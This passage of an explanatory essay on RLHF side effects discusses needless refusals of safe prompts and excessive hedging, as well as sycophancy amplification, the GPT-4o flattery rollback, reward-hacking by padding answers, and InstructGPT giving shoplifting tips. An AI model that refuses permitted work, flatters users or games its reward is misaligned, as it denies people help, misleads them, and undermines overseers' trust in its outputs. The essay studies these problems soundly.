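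RLHF can enlarge raters' slight preference for agreement, just as it enlarges their slight preference for familiar text. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer agreement 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy agrees in about 74% of its answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing with a false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, with β now the weight of the KL penalty. Ideal training changes the probability of agreement by

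$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training increases agreement when m₁ is greater than m₀. This can happen even if corrections score higher on average, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 3. Training then lowers the odds of agreement by about 18% if β is 2, but multiplies them by more than five if β is 0.5.

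Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user had stated a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Although the reward models discouraged sycophancy on most questions, a version of the model trained with PPO was still more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

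Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results. As they optimised harder against Claude 2's reward model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### Whether human feedback is to blame

Base models can be sycophantic before anyone has rated their answers. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that their large pretrained models already tended to repeat a user's stated views, and that RLHF did not remove this tendency. Base models are trained to predict text, and people in online conversations often talk to others who share their opinions, so a message that states a political view is evidence that the reply will share it.

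This finding rules out raters as the only source, but it is compatible with the formula from Shapira and colleagues. If the starting model never agreed with false claims, p would be zero and training would have nothing to amplify. The model could learn to agree with false claims in pretraining, and RLHF could then strengthen or weaken that tendency depending on how the reward model scores agreement.

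Raters' preference for agreement also seems weaker when we account for whether the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly answers in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

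| Source of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable, since an assistant should confirm a correct claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters like flattery. But Chatbot Arena is a serious exception, because its users strongly preferred agreement on moral and personal questions where they were wrong. A reward model might also learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with invalid ones too.

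The source of the ratings seems to matter, though the three sets also differ in their questions and instructions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A user with a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not have that misconception.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a possible risk to mental health.

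The software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings.

A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the message, so the episode fits the conjecture about users who rate their own conversations. OpenAI did not release a matching update trained on ratings from independent raters, so the episode doesn't test the conjecture. It does show that optimising for what users like can produce a model many of them dislike. Someone may enjoy each compliment but be annoyed or harmed after a week of them.

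OpenAI could restore an earlier version within days, but preventing a repeat is harder. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promises to change its training and the standing instructions it gives ChatGPT, and to add more safeguards for honesty. It also concedes that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement is β log(m₁/m₀). In the example where raters prefer agreement 56% of the time, this is 0.24, and it would bring agreement back from 74% to 20%. They did not try the method, but cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Training this way requires a detector that can recognise both the false claim and the model's agreement with it, and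 the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Sharma and colleagues made a simpler change by giving Claude 2's reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Choosing answers by the new scores gave more truthful results than using the original scores. The reward model evidently had some information about truth that it did not use by default, much as GPT-3 could answer questions better after a suitable prompt.

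Retraining on better ratings would not remove every cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to invite it. Inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points when they put a profile of the user directly before the message. Assistants increasingly keep such information about their users. The researchers also trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about three points higher than when the instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to cause the problem, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. So even if AI judges replace human raters, the judges' instructions can still make a model sycophantic.

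### Long answers and excessive caution

Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, training against a reward model produced very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. They offer two explanations. Longer answers may be better within the range covered by the reward model's training data, and the model may wrongly extrapolate that trend beyond it. Or informative answers may tend to be long, and the reward model may score answers on their length instead of their information.

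Suppose each additional 100 tokens goes with 0.5 more points of reward in the training comparisons, but no answer is longer than 300 tokens. If the reward model extends this pattern to longer answers, a 1,000-token answer scores 4.5 points more than an equally good 100-token one, and the reward model predicts that raters would prefer it 99% of the time. The language model can get this reward by padding its answers, which is much easier than adding useful content.

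To discourage padding, a developer can subtract a small amount of reward for each token, but the right amount for a factual question would cut an essay short. Comparisons in which a short answer beats a padded one address the cause more directly, because they give the reward model evidence that length alone has no value. The comparisons need to include answers as long as the ones the language model has started to write.

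InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the cannonball's size and the pumpkin's material among the unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general. They did not test this explanation.

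Their TruthfulQA scores show that caution can make a model less informative. They told a version of the model trained without the extra pretraining text to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The share of true answers rose from 75.5% to 94.4%, but the share that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. These scores are automatic, so only the direction of each change is reliable.

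Ouyang and colleagues suggest reducing hedging by finding prompts that provoke it and adding them to the training data. Contractors could then rank a direct answer above a vague one where the facts are clear. But if they favor directness too much, the model will learn to sound certain when it isn't.

### From harmful answers to needless refusals

When someone asked GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT answered the question, suggesting targeting a quiet part of the shop and switching bar codes. Training had made it better at following instructions, and raters had prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness when labeling its training data.

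The same thing happened with offensive language. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models unfinished sentences to complete and used an automatic tool to score the results, with higher scores for more toxic text. The table shows the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
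| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

GPT-3 barely responded to either instruction, while InstructGPT responded to both. Reinforcement learning seems to have added most of the extra toxicity, since the SFT model stayed close to GPT-3. Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues noted that the same method could train a model to refuse. They did not do this because whether an answer is harmful depends on how it is used. For example, a company might want toxic sentences so that it can train a filter to detect them.

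Developers who did train their models to refuse soon found that the models also refused harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues tested for this in *XSTest* (2023) with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright when run with Meta's standard instructions. It had apparently learned to react more to words such as "kill" than to what the user was asking.

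Needless refusals are hard to avoid because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and an assistant refuses 95% of those and only 2% of the rest. It will refuse 95 harmful requests and about 2,000 harmless ones. A rater who sees one dangerous answer at a time can easily judge that a refusal would have been better, but never sees the 2,000 harmless requests that were refused.

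Pairs of similar safe and unsafe requests can teach a model the difference, provided raters penalise a refusal of the safe one. Another method uses separate models to screen the user's request and the assistant's answer. Anthropic tested such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system blocked most attempts to get dangerous information out of the assistant, and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. That figure isn't directly comparable with Llama 2's much higher refusal rate on XSTest, because XSTest consists entirely of prompts chosen to look dangerous. The screening also added about 24% to the cost of running the model.

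### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is performance that a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues found one on several academic tests. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, and the version they used includes some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first with no examples in the prompt and then with a few.

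| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT, with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

Mixing in next-token training on pretraining text recovered much of the lost benchmark performance and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It doubled the training time but did not noticeably change how much contractors liked the answers. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked poorly. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

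With no examples in the prompt, InstructGPT still scored well below GPT-3 on DROP. With a few, it matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and was only two points behind on DROP, so it had kept most of the ability. Part of the loss may have come from how it worded its answers. The SQuAD and DROP scores measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer that adds two words to the reference "25 to 44" scores only 75%. The loss on translation is harder to explain this way, because InstructGPT stayed about three points behind even with examples.

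Reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the low scores on DROP. A model trained on demonstrations alone scored 15.8 with no examples in the prompt, nearly as low as the RLHF models.

Cuconasu and colleagues found a similar loss when models answered questions from retrieved documents, a common business use. In the main tests of *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024), base models beat their instruction-tuned versions by an average of 20%. This task suits a base model because the documents and question can form a prompt that an answer would naturally follow. A company that already has such a prompt may therefore get more from the base model, but one that needs conversation or refusals probably won't.

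Developers can avoid much of the tax by including the tasks they care about in post-training. SmolLM3's post-training included school mathematics and raised the model's best score on it. The tax is more likely to persist in qualities that post-training does not reward, such as calibration and variety, and developers who don't measure these will not notice the loss.
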